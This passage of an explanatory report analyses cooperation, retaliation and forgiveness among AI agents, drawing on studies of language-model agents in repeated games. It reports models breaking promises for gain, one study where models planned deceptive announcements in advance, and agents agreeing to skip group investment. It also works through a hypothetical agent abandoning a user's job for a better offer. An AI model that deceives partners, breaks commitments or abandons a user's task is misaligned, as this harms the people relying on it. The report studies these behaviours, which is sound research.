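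This measure can't distinguish a grudge from a fair response. An agent that plays tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection, so it looks as unforgiving as one that plays grim trigger. The difference appears after the partner starts cooperating again, when only tit-for-tat resumes cooperating. A should therefore check the logs to see whether a new partner ever went back to working with someone who had let it down.

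### Promises broken for gain

The players discussed so far made no promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models that did make public promises, and they broke them in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Tang and colleagues contrast these broken promises with the empty commitments in their own study, because these models could have done what they announced.

That figure overstates how often the models defected in this report's sense. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. The researchers also told the models to maximize their own payout. Many of the deviations harmed nobody. When a model could gain by breaking its word without hurting the group, it broke its word 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense, which is the case closest to B's better offer.

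Most of the models also usually broke their word without mentioning it. Another model read their written reasoning in about 20,000 cases and mostly found little or no sign that they had noticed. Written reasoning is incomplete evidence of what a model takes into account, but if an agent doesn't notice that it has broken a promise, its partner can't count on it to apologize unprompted.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models played ten rounds in groups of five and made their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan before announcing anything. After each round, agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. In the games where agents broke their word most, their private plans had already described the deception in more than 90% of cases.

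In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each scores 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but whoever orders the expensive dish shifts most of its price onto the others. One Llama-4-Maverick agent at a table with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.02 on average, while the Claude agents scored 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it scored 0.82 and they scored 2.37. The Llama agent behaved as if the others' announcements were binding. The scores at the Claude table are consistent with the Llama agent ordering the cheap dish in about half the rounds while the others always ordered the expensive one. It could have scored 2 by always ordering the expensive dish, but the gap in scores persisted through all ten rounds.

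A Claude agent and four GPT agents reached a different result. They began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Each still scored 2 instead of 3. They trusted each other's announcements more but cooperated no more than before, so A shouldn't take a high trust score as a sign that a partner will cooperate.

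An agent that breaks its announcement isn't always defecting. Five Llama agents ordered a different dish from the one they had announced 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They scored nearly 3 each.

### Agreeing not to cooperate

Agents can also establish common ground and use it to coordinate on an option that is worse for the group. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly divide their money between a private investment and a group investment that returned more in total but split the returns equally. In one run, the agents told each other that they were all investing privately because the guaranteed private return was "too reliable to risk on the group pot".

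The researchers compared agents given only a basic role description with agents also given instructions based on theories of collaboration, such as keeping track of what teammates understand. The table shows the percentage of investments that went to the group.

| Model | 3 agents, basic | 3 agents, with theory | 9 agents, basic | 9 agents, with theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 61.2 | 82.9 | 0 | 13.2 |
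| Qwen3.6 | 0 | 56.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0 | 83.1 | 0.8 | 64.3 |

The instructions greatly changed Claude's behaviour and improved its teams' results. In teams of six, agents ended up with about 13,400 each on average, compared with 3,300 without the instructions. GPT-5.5's behaviour hardly changed, although in groups of three its reported confidence in the team's shared understanding rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The figures vary a lot between conditions, so any single figure is weak evidence, but GPT-5.5 invested almost nothing in the group in any condition.

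Chen and colleagues call the private investments defection, which they are in the game theorist's sense. But the agents had told each other what they would do, so nobody broke a commitment. Similarly, A and B could release each other by agreeing to drop the change and take other jobs, but the user would still be waiting for the change.

### Whom retaliation and forgiveness protect

Retaliation makes exploiting A less profitable, which protects whoever bears A's losses. Forgiveness protects the partnership from accidents and misunderstandings. The user needs both halves of the change and gets nothing in a week when either agent defects. The table shows what follows one accidental failure if both agents use the same policy and nothing else goes wrong.

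| Policy | Points the pair loses, out of 6 a week | Later weeks without a working change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 4 in every later week | All |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 in every later week | All |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 in total, on average | 2, on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 in total | 1 |

Tit-for-tat is a tolerable outcome when judged by the agents' scores, which are five-sixths of what they could have been, but the user never gets a working change again.

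If B defects every week, forgiveness does no better for the user than retaliation. A scores 1 by always retaliating and only 0.67 by forgiving a third of the time, and either way the change doesn't ship unless someone else writes the client.

A can avoid some of this by treating the job in progress separately from its future dealings with B. It can finish the migration with another partner or move the records back, so that customers can read their orders, and then turn down B's next proposal unless B pays for the loss. Stopping the migration halfway to punish B would hurt the customers more than B.

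B may come to rely on A's sense of duty. If A always rescues the job and agrees to the next one, B can take the better offer every week, which in the long run harms the user too. A therefore needs another way to deter B, such as a penalty agreed in advance, a record that other partners will see, or a refusal to start another job. Refusing is a weak threat if B can find a new partner the same day, for the same reason that easy exit helps serial defectors.

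### What the repeated game leaves out

Every week of the game starts afresh with the same four possible results, but in a joint project the damage from a defection depends on when it happens. B does far more damage by leaving halfway through the migration than by leaving before any records have moved. It doesn't make sense to forgive every defection at the same rate when one can do a hundred times as much damage as another.

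A's threat to retaliate weakens as the partners near their joint goal, because B knows that little work remains in which A could carry it out. The threat is therefore weakest when the user has most to lose, unless A and B expect to work together again. A could reduce the risk by scheduling B's part early, or by withholding part of B's payment until the client works.

The players in the game have no shared goal. Each cooperates to earn points, so the scores don't distinguish a partner who cares whether the change ships from one who is waiting for a better moment to leave. The rules treat defecting like any other move, and they include no way for B to ask to leave or for A to agree. If A had agreed to let B go, the scores would still show B with 5 and A with 0.
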